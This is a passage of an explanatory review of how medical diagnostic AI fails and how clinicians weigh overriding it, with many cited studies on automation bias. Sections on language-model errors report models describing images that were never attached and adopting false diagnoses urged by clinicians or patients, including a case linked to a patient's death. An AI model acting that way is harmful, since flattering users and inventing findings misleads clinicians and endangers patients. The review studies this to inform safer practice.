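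Previous surgery can also put a patient outside what the model was built to handle. The hip-fracture model could not analyse images that showed metalwork from an earlier operation, according to HealthITAnalytics. The metalwork at least gives the clinician an obvious reason to set the software aside.

The effect is less clear in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, which covers 309 new cancers in the opposite breast. AI and radiologists both found 205 of them, AI alone found 66, and radiologists alone found 38. Of the 38 that AI missed, 68% were in women who had had breast-conserving surgery for their first cancer, compared with 53% of the cancers that both found. Radiologists usually know about earlier surgery and can consult old images, which may have helped them. But 38 cases are few, and a scar over the new cancer can't explain the difference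 because the surgery was on the other breast.

Clinicians are better placed to catch errors caused by missing information than any other kind. For example, the treating doctor would have a patient's negative D-dimer result, but software that reads only the scan would not. It helps for the clinician to ask whether they know something relevant to the diagnosis that the model was not given.

### Faulty labels

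Specialists rarely re-examine every training image. More often, software reads old radiology reports and turns their wording into labels. Zech and colleagues had too few reports of hernia to train such software, so they labelled an X-ray positive whenever its report contained the word "hernia". By that rule, "no hernia" counts as a hernia. (Their study was about pneumonia, so this shortcut in labelling did not affect its main result.)

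In two large public collections of chest X-rays, Pedersen and colleagues found a blank grey image and an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases. They also found a chest drain in three of five images that software had labelled as having none. Five images are far too few to estimate an error rate, but researchers use labels like these to check whether models rely on drains.

A model trained on mislabelled images learns the errors, and if the test images are mislabelled in the same way, its wrong answers are scored as correct. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* compared two collections of children's X-rays that researchers had sorted into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. Standard models did well on the first, a public collection. The second came from a hospital where doctors had confirmed each diagnosis with tests for the germ as well as X-rays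 and symptoms. On that collection, the average F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) was up to 0.19 lower, and the score for viral pneumonia was up to 0.32 lower. The two hospitals' patients may also have differed, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

Accurate labels can also mislead if they come from patients unlike those the model will assess. Examining a thyroid nodule after surgery gives a reliable diagnosis, but surgeons mostly remove nodules that already look suspicious. Li and Wang warn against applying predictive values from surgical patients to people having a nodule assessed for the first time. Clinicians can't detect these problems from a single prediction, so an auditor has to re-read the images or follow up the patients who never had surgery.

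### Errors particular to language models

General language models can make all of these mistakes, and they can also describe things that aren't there. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, again with no image attached. It named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose, and heart attack and melanoma were among the most common. If an image fails to upload and the clinician gets no warning, the model may still report a serious disease.

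Not every model does this. With no image attached, Gemma-4 declined every question that Lotfinia and colleagues asked about whether a disease was present.

Even when a model receives the image, the image may influence the answer less than the answer suggests. Lotfinia and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly and replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, for whom the opposite answer was correct. Four of the eight systems responded to the image but still kept about half of their original answers. Some of those unchanged answers are ordinary misreadings of the new X-ray. A fifth system, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes whatever image it was given. On 200 test cases, the systems scored between 50% and 73%, while two radiologists scored 82% and 86%. The systems were openly available models, not the strongest of 2026. A clinician who has the image can check whether it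 shows the finding the model describes.

The order in which a language model receives information also affects its diagnosis, especially if the clinician's own opinion comes first. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight models in 21 versions, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each version received each case alone, then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses, and then with a misleading list that left out the correct diagnosis. They instructed the models to do their own analysis.

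With the misleading list, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. With the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often, but some of that gain was copying, because the diagnosis was on the list.

The misleading notes also contained harmful next steps, some of which doctors had rated as potentially fatal. In 20 attempts, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 26% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro.

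Models that rarely abandon a correct diagnosis can also be hard to correct when they are wrong. When the researchers argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave up a correct answer 97% of the time, while the versions of GPT-5 that reasoned first did so only 6% to 7% of the time. But when those versions of GPT-5 started out wrong, a sound argument changed their answer in only about 27% of cases. For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues advise getting the model's answer before entering one's own. A clinician who enters their own diagnosis first can't count such a model's agreement as a second opinion.

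*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) begins with Joe Riley, who had leukaemia. His AI system wrongly convinced him that he also had a rare complication, and he refused the treatment his cancer doctor recommended. By the time he agreed to it, it was too late, and he died.

In one experiment, researchers gave nine models 1,391 written cases. A simulated patient described the symptoms, received a diagnosis and then insisted three times on a different, false one without adding any medical facts. On average, the models adopted the false diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the true one. Some models even accepted diseases that the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B did so in half of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

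A model can reject a patient's mistaken diagnosis and still abandon the right one. When the patient's false belief was close to the truth, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, often to a third disease that nobody had suggested. When a patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis 65% of the time on average. High confidence gave limited protection against such doubt. Even the steadiest model dropped 27% of the diagnoses to which it had given its top confidence rating.

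Real patients may argue less persistently than the simulated one, and the results might have been different if the researchers had not switched off the models' extended reasoning. Even so, a diagnosis that changes when nobody has supplied a new fact is a warning sign that is easy to spot.

### Causes and warning signs

| Cause | Warning sign | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through a visible object | A drain, cable or ink mark in the image | At the bedside |
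| Shortcut through the hospital or scanner | Accuracy falls at a new site or on a new machine | Only in an audit |
| Hidden subgroup | The model contradicts an obvious finding | At the bedside |
| Hidden subgroup with no obvious feature | Errors cluster in one set of patients | Only in an audit |
| Patient unlike the training data | Age, skin colour or suspected disease falls outside the groups in the product's published tests | At the bedside, if the developer reports those groups |
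| Poor or unusual image | Blur, bad framing, or a repeat image that reverses the answer | At the bedside |
| Missing fact | The clinician knows of surgery, an examination finding or a test result that the model lacks | At the bedside |
| Faulty labels | A specialist's second reading or later follow-up contradicts the labels | Only in an audit |
| Invented finding | The description doesn't match the image, or the upload failed | At the bedside |
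| Agreement with the clinician or patient | The model repeats an opinion it has just received, or changes its diagnosis without new facts | At the bedside |

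## When is a doctor right to overrule a model that is usually correct?

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl made the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula that is usually right about a man predicts from his habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should predict that he will stay at home, because a broken leg makes going very unlikely and the formula had no information about it.

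Doctors sometimes know a fact that decisively rules out the model's answer. If software flags a mass on a scan, and the doctor knows that surgeons removed the same mass last week and found it harmless, the doctor can disregard the flag. Most findings are much weaker, and people tend to treat too many of them as decisive. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed research comparing experts with statistical formulas and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. The formulas were simple and predate modern AI, but the same arithmetic applies to any accurate model.

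### Six errors caught, nine correct answers lost

Suppose a model is right for 90 of 100 patients. A doctor reviews every prediction and corrects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, but also rejects 9 of the 90 correct ones. The doctor ends up with 87 correct answers, made up of 81 accepted predictions and 6 corrections. That is three fewer than if the doctor had accepted every prediction, even though the doctor caught most of the model's errors.

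Even the total of 87 is right only if the doctor replaces each rejected error with the correct diagnosis. When the question is yes or no, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. But when the model names one disease out of hundreds, a doctor can correctly reject it and then choose another wrong one. If that happened with 3 of the 6 errors, the total would fall to 84.

To break even, a doctor who puts 6 errors right can afford to lose 6 of the 90 correct answers, or 6.7%. In general:

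break-even rate of wrong rejection = share of errors rejected × (1 − accuracy) ÷ accuracy

| Patients the model gets right | Errors the doctor rejects (60%) | Correct predictions the doctor can afford to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | 120 of 200 | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| 900 of 1,000 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 900 (6.7%) |
| 980 of 1,000 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 980 (1.2%) |

When a model improves, doctors have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers they could wrongly overrule. A doctor whose overrides improved results with last year's software can therefore make results worse with this year's better version, even while working the same way.

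However, the doctor can be selective about overrides. Only 6 of the 15 in the first example were right, and dropping the least well-founded ones could turn the loss into a gain. In the earlier invented group of patients whose old surgical scars the model misclassified as disease, 35 of 40 flags were false. A doctor who rejected those 40 flags and accepted every other prediction would make 35 right rejections and 5 wrong ones.

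### When one mistake is worse than the other

Counting correct answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the first example, the doctor prevents 6 wrong acceptances and causes 9 wrong rejections. Overriding the model therefore reduces total harm if a wrong acceptance is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a wrong rejection (9 ÷ 6).

Whether it is worse for a doctor to wrongly accept or wrongly reject a model's prediction usually depends on what the model predicted, because an illness goes untreated if the doctor accepts a mistaken all-clear or rejects a correct warning.

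If missing a disease is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, a doctor who overrides the model's all-clears does more good than harm when more than 1 in 11 of those overrides is right, but one who dismisses its flags needs to be right more than 10 times in 11. A hunch strong enough to justify another scan for a patient the model cleared can therefore be far too weak to justify sending home a patient it flagged. The ratio of harms differs between diseases and is probably smaller for a lung clot than for a fast-growing cancer.

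### What one extra finding is worth

In an invented example, a model estimates a 20% chance of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. The doctor has examined the patient and found a sign that the model had no access to. The sign appears in 40% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without it, so it is 8 times as common in patients with pneumonia (a likelihood ratio of 8).

To combine the two, the doctor converts the probability to odds and multiplies:

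odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. If the model is well calibrated, the doctor has good reason to think this patient probably has pneumonia, even if the model made no mistake with the X-ray. A weaker sign, with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the probability to only 33%.

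The calculation fails if the model has already used the finding. If the sign is a shadow on the X-ray, the 20% already reflects it, and without the shadow the model would have given about 3%. A doctor who multiplies the odds by 8 again counts the shadow twice and gets 67% instead of the correct 20%.

Many findings are already partly reflected in the model's score. An X-ray doesn't show a fever, but feverish patients may have worse-looking X-rays, in which case the score already includes some of the evidence that the fever provides. The doctor therefore needs the finding's likelihood ratio among patients with the same model score. A sign that is 8 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it might be only twice as common when the comparison is limited to patients scored at 20%. The sign would then raise the probability of pneumonia from 20% to only 33%. Textbooks don't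 list these ratios, so the doctor has to estimate them, and it is usually safer to assume that a finding adds less than its textbook value.

Radiologists seem to count evidence twice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without the patient's history, and with and without predictions from CheXpert. CheXpert is a 2019 model that uses only the image. The researchers scored both the radiologists and the model against a panel of five chest specialists, and the model alone did better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the panel's. Seeing the model's predictions brought no improvement on average, even though the radiologists moved their estimates towards them. The predictions improved the radiologists' estimates when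 the model gave disease a very low probability, but made them less accurate when it gave an intermediate one.

The explanation that best fitted the data is that the radiologists gave the model too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the model too little weight can't by itself make decisions worse than they would be without AI, because the radiologist still adjusts in the right direction, just not far enough. Treating the prediction as independent can make decisions worse, because the radiologist may count the same evidence twice. For example, a radiologist who half-suspects disease because of a faint shadow, and then learns that the model also gives disease a moderate probability, may take this as a second piece of evidence when both judgments are based on the same shadow.

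The specialists on the panel had seen each patient's history, which probably made radiologists who saw it look a little better by comparison.

### From a probability to a decision

A doctor doesn't need to be sure of a disease to treat it. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American doctors, worked out how likely it has to be:

treatment threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H)

The treatment threshold is H/(B + H), where B is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease and H is how much it harms one who doesn't. If the benefit is 3 times the harm, the threshold is 25%. The model's estimate of the probability of disease, 20%, is below that and the doctor's, 67%, is above it, so the extra finding changes the decision. If the benefit is 9 times the harm, the threshold is 10%. Both estimates are above that, so the patient should get the treatment whether the doctor or the model is right.

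The doctor can also order a test before deciding on treatment. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Below the lower threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor tests and uses the result to decide whether to treat. If the thresholds were 5% and 60%, for example, the doctor would test at the model's estimate of 20% but treat immediately at their own estimate of 67%. If the doctor can't tell how much of the finding the model had already used, the true probability could be anywhere between 20% and 67%, and testing is the right choice over most of that range.

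A doctor can also override a model without disagreeing with its estimate, because the threshold for flagging a patient may differ from the threshold for treatment. Software that flags patients at a 50% probability of disease will not flag a patient at 20%. If the treatment threshold is 10%, a doctor who treats that patient overrides the software's all-clear but accepts its probability. A doctor who sees only whether the patient was flagged can't tell from the software that the probability is above the treatment threshold.

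### Do doctors know things that models don't?

A doctor may have useful information that an algorithm lacks and still be less accurate overall, because the doctor uses the rest of the information less consistently. Comparing their overall accuracy therefore can't show when the doctor should overrule the algorithm. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, instead looked for pairs of patients who were identical in the data available to the algorithm. If doctors make different decisions about such patients and are right more often than chance would explain, they must be using information the algorithm doesn't have.

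The researchers studied 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a long-established points system that uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. Admission counted as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Discharge counted as wrong if the patient died or had to be readmitted in that time. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients and were right for 55%. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60%, and would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed it, compared with the doctors' 99%.

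So the score did slightly better. But among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. In the rest, it would have made no difference because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The score does not include, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask about.

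The 42-to-2 split may overstate what the doctors knew. A patient already in hospital is more likely to get an urgent procedure, and the procedure counts as evidence that admission was right. The researchers argue that this problem is limited because a different specialist normally decided on the procedure and because they also tracked readmissions.

Doctors can catch some of a model's errors even when they have only the same information as the model. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight leading models from a public competition at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, on 500 chest X-rays. Their answers were judged against the majority view of five other radiologists. Overall, the three radiologists did no better than the models. But among the 148 patients (29.6%) for whom all eight models reported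 a collapse, the radiologists recognised some of the false alarms and outscored every model on a measure that gives no credit for always answering yes.

Whether they should have overruled the models is a different matter. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not, which gives these totals:

| | Right rejections (of 42) | Wrong rejections (of 106) | Correct answers (of 148) |
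|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | – | – | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

When they disagreed with the models, two radiologists were right about as often as they were wrong, and one was wrong more often than right. Their opinions were still informative. When the first radiologist saw a collapse, the patient had one 79% of the time, compared with 49% when that radiologist saw none. A "no" from this radiologist is a good reason to look again, but not enough to dismiss the models' finding. The radiologists had only the X-ray, so a doctor who could also examine the patient might do better. However, the radiologists may have agreed with the reference standard partly because other radiologists had set it.

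### When doctor and model make the same mistakes

A doctor is most useful as a check on a model if the two go wrong on different patients. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave 2,133 written cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have long since overtaken. They compared the models' lists of five likely diagnoses with lists physicians had entered on an online platform. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed. Physicians missed it in 49% of all cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

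Adding one physician's list of diagnoses to a model's improved the results for all five models, even though four of the five did better on their own than the average physician. But the physicians answered without seeing the models' lists, and a formula combined the two, so no physician had to decide whether to give up their own answer for a model's different one. The cases also came from a teaching platform that probably left out both routine patients and very rare ones, and the researchers regard the gain as an upper limit on what to expect in practice.

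The errors were also not independent. The model with the fewest misses failed in 34% of cases and the physicians in 49%, so by chance both would fail in about 17%, but the published figures imply that both failed in about 24%. Some cases are hard for everyone, and Amoei and colleagues suggest that language models may also learn doctors' misleading habits of thought from their training text. They cite a software engineering experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

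They propose that each hospital measure this overlap before it adopts a language model. Clinicians diagnose a set of the hospital's own past cases without help, the model diagnoses the same cases from the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference standard. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
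| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), or about 7 patients. In the audit, both are wrong for 15 patients (1.5%), 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example limit, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance.

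That limit would be very hard to apply. Shared errors are so rare that even a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the true diagnosis for that many patients, and Amoei and colleagues know of none that has published such an audit of its own cases.

In the same table, the clinician and the model disagree with exactly one of them right in 140 cases, and in 80 of those it is the model. A clinician who always kept their own answer would be right 905 times, and one who always followed the model would be right 925 times. Someone who could always tell which of them was right would reach 985. In the remaining 15 cases both are wrong, so choosing between them can't help. That is about 8 more shared errors than chance would produce, but choosing badly in disagreements could cause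 far more errors than that. Amoei and colleagues would send disagreements to a second clinician who forms an independent opinion.

So far, people working with AI have not chosen well enough between their own answers and the AI's to beat whichever is better alone. Amoei and colleagues report that a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues found no reliable advantage of this kind for clinicians working with language models. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises an earlier review of 106 experiments, not all of them medical, in which people with AI did slightly worse on average than the better of the two. People with AI did better than people without it in 85% of the studies. A doctor who does better with AI than without it may still be rejecting too many of its correct answers.

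*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. The correct diagnosis was among the top three 37.2% of the time for doctors without AI, 57.5% for doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. The doctors with AI gave a first answer before they saw the suggestions. That answer was wrong when GPT-5's was right 178 times, and in 93 of those the doctor's final answer was still wrong. Of the 69 first answers that were right, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, but GPT-5 was right so often that doctors saw few incorrect suggestions.

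## How often do doctors notice that a prediction is wrong?

A good model is rarely wrong, so researchers would need a very large number of cases to see how doctors respond to its mistakes. In most experiments, researchers therefore give clinicians written cases or scans with suggestions that seem to come from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. In some of these experiments, clinicians followed most of the wrong suggestions, while in others they ignored nearly all the suggestions, including the good ones.

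### Wrong suggestions that clinicians followed

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious each mammogram looked, using the standard categories. A simulated AI suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were correct for the ten practice images, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of images when the suggestion was correct, but for only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced chose correctly for 82% and 46%, respectively.

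These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they can't show how much of the 60-point gap among the least experienced is harm from bad suggestions and how much is help from good ones. Sánchez (2026) includes the experiment among the nine main studies in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

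General practitioners did even worse with skin lesions. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, an online survey, 50 GPs used a fictitious AI tool. When the tool's diagnosis was right, the share of correct diagnoses by GPs rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. When it was wrong, only 10% of the GPs correctly disagreed.

Doctors with training in AI also follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered critically evaluating a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases. These physicians averaged 73.3%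 on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18 points.

Those averages cover all six cases. If the errors lowered performance only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or roughly 37 points for the leading diagnosis. However, the other group received correct advice rather than no advice, so even a physician who rightly ignored a flawed recommendation would have lacked the help that group had.

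*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by Hudes, describes a 2026 medRxiv preprint in which 225 physicians judged neurocritical cases with advice from an AI. When researchers had steered the advice towards harm, physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

Clinicians can also accept advice they partly distrust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians from a paid online panel. Each participant saw 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written with GPT-4, of which 11 were deliberately wrong, and learned after each decision whether the recommendation had been correct.

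The participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations they saw, or half. They also did not accept 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%), but in 26 of those cases they ran out of time under a 45-second limit. On a scale from 1 to 7, they trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones. So on average they sensed a difference, but it was often too small to make them reject the advice. The format may have contributed, because someone with a mild doubt could only accept or reject, while in a clinic they could ask a colleague or order a test. Nurses also do not usually make the final diagnosis, and the study was not designed to test whether they could.

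### Outcomes that contradict the AI

A doctor who accepts a wrong prediction may notice the error later, when patients do not respond as the model predicted. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians to test whether they use this evidence. The experiments concerned treatment rather than diagnosis.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, and in the first experiment 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

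The 105 physicians in that experiment gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. That amounts to about ten more untreated patients, and about five fewer recoveries, for every 30 patients in the second group. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

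In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The 118 physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other, when the correct answer was 0 for both.

One reason may be that physicians who follow the label see less of the evidence against it. The physicians in the second experiment treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients, so an average participant saw about 16 recover after taking the drug and only four or five recover without it. The recovery rate was the same for treated and untreated patients, but a physician who mainly remembers treated patients getting better will think the drug works. The physician would have had to leave more patients untreated, against the AI's advice, to discover the error.

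Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so it was reasonable to trust it at first. This lack of information does less to explain why they rated a useless drug as moderately effective after seeing 60 outcomes. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the experiment.

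### Good advice that clinicians ignored

Dermatologists in a German study hardly used the AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed images of 24 skin lesions to 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate, and set it to be wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions.

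Dermatologists whose first answer was right kept it 86% of the time when the AI was wrong, but those whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one only 10% of the time when the AI was right. Seeing the AI's ratings raised their accuracy by about one percentage point, to 65%. If they had followed the AI on every lesion, they would have been right on 19 of the 24, or 79%.

The full counts also show why it matters to record a clinician's answer before the AI's advice appears:

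| Dermatologist's answer | AI right (4,237 answers) | AI wrong (1,115 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 2,847 | 487 |
| Wrong before, right after | 139 | 3 |
| Right before, wrong after | 6 | 82 |
| Wrong before and after | 1,245 | 543 |

When the AI was wrong, 625 of the dermatologists' 1,115 final answers (56%) were wrong too. But 543 of those had been wrong before the dermatologists saw the AI's advice, and only 82 changed from right to wrong afterward. So the final answers alone overstate how often the AI misled them. The scoring also somewhat overstates the dermatologists' errors, because it counted a rating near the middle of the scale as wrong whatever the lesion was. The mammography results may include many errors that the AI didn't cause, since the published percentages don't separate radiologists whom the AI misled from those who would have chosen the wrong category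 anyway.

The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues also gave the AI too little weight. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, dermatologists worked with a real melanoma classifier and were more willing to change their minds than those in Küper's study. When they were wrong and the classifier was right, they switched their answer 46% of the time. Reliance on AI can therefore differ several-fold even within one specialty.

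According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 75% of studies of algorithmic advice find algorithm aversion, which is strongest among experts. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians gained little from a strong model, but they may have asked it poor questions as well as rejected good answers.

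Neither extreme is inevitable. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases in which a real system's advice was often poor. This too was a treatment task: the physicians had to decide how to support a sepsis patient's circulation. A panel of five experts had scored every option in advance. Physicians who saw the system's plain recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with only 31.8% if they had always followed it.

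Sivaraman and colleagues also report that physicians who had no advice chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time. The physicians who saw the recommendations therefore did better than both the system and the unaided physicians, which is rare in studies of people working with AI. They often adapted a weak recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. The nurses in Choudhury's study did not have that option.

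### Experience, trust and the kind of error

Experience usually helps clinicians resist wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the AI was wrong, and did just as well when it was right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady despite bad advice, while medical students deferred to it more. The GPs who knew more dermatology were better at rejecting the wrong readings of skin lesions, so knowledge of the field may matter as much as years in practice.

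However, specialists can also be misled. In *Do as AI say*, an earlier web experiment with eight chest X-ray cases, sizeable groups of both radiologists and less specialised doctors repeatedly followed incorrect advice.

Experience can also make doctors less willing to accept correct advice. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists were slightly more likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, but slightly less likely to give up a wrong answer when the AI was right. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Dermatologists with up to five years' experience gained 0.7 percentage points from the AI and those with more experience gained 1.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

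Similarly, dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of both its correct and its incorrect advice. Raising or lowering doctors' trust in a system therefore reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, doctors have to get better at telling which predictions are wrong.

The evidence on confidence is weaker. In Küper's study, confidence made no difference to the link between trust and reliance, although doctors who are sure of their first answer might be expected to be less swayed by the AI. In the nurse study, more self-confident participants distinguished more sharply between correct and wrong recommendations. However, the study measured self-confidence with a general questionnaire that included statements such as "I feel positive and energized about life", so the score is a poor measure of how sure they were of a diagnosis.

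Plausible errors should be harder to catch than absurd ones, but few of these experiments varied plausibility directly. Choudhury and colleagues report indirect evidence from cases that participants found harder to diagnose, where the gap in trust between correct and wrong recommendations was about 0.3 points smaller. This may be because people who don't know the answer have less to compare the AI's answer with. The gap was wider among participants with more than ten years' experience, but both findings are tentative because the study had only 68 participants. Trials that attach a persuasive explanation to a wrong answer test plausibility more directly.

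Clinicians might also accept a wrong prediction because the ones before it were correct. Every participant in the nurse study saw four correct recommendations and then a wrong one. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust dropped from 5.4 to 3.6 at the wrong recommendation, before participants were told it was wrong. Across both sets, only 28 of the 68 participants accepted it, a lower share than for wrong recommendations overall. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review, describes another experiment in which the order of correct and incorrect suggestions made no difference to whether physicians accepted later ones. Clinicians might still become complacent after months of working with a reliable system, which a session with a few dozen cases can't reproduce.

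### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers made 21% of the suggestions wrong in Küper's study, 30% in the mammography experiment and 52% in the nurse study. Clinicians who use a good model will see errors less often, so they may be less alert than the participants were. If so, the experiments overestimate the share of errors that doctors catch in practice.

Scepticism also looks more useful than it is when the model is often wrong. In the nurse study, participants made the right choice (accepting a correct recommendation or rejecting a wrong one) 942 times out of 1,428, whereas accepting every recommendation would have been right only 680 times. If they rejected correct and wrong predictions at the same rates with a model that is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, they would reject 50 of the 100 wrong predictions and about 148 of the 900 correct ones. They would then make the right choice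 for about 802 patients, compared with 900 if they accepted everything. However, participants might reject fewer correct predictions once they saw that the model was usually right.

Planted errors may also differ in kind from real ones. Küper and colleagues chose at random which lesions the AI would get wrong. A real model is more likely to fail on hard cases, where the doctor may well make the same mistake without the AI.

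Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had difficult conditions. An assistant built on GPT-4o suggested diagnoses during every consultation, but the doctors could see the suggestions in only some of them. The researchers planted no errors in its suggestions.

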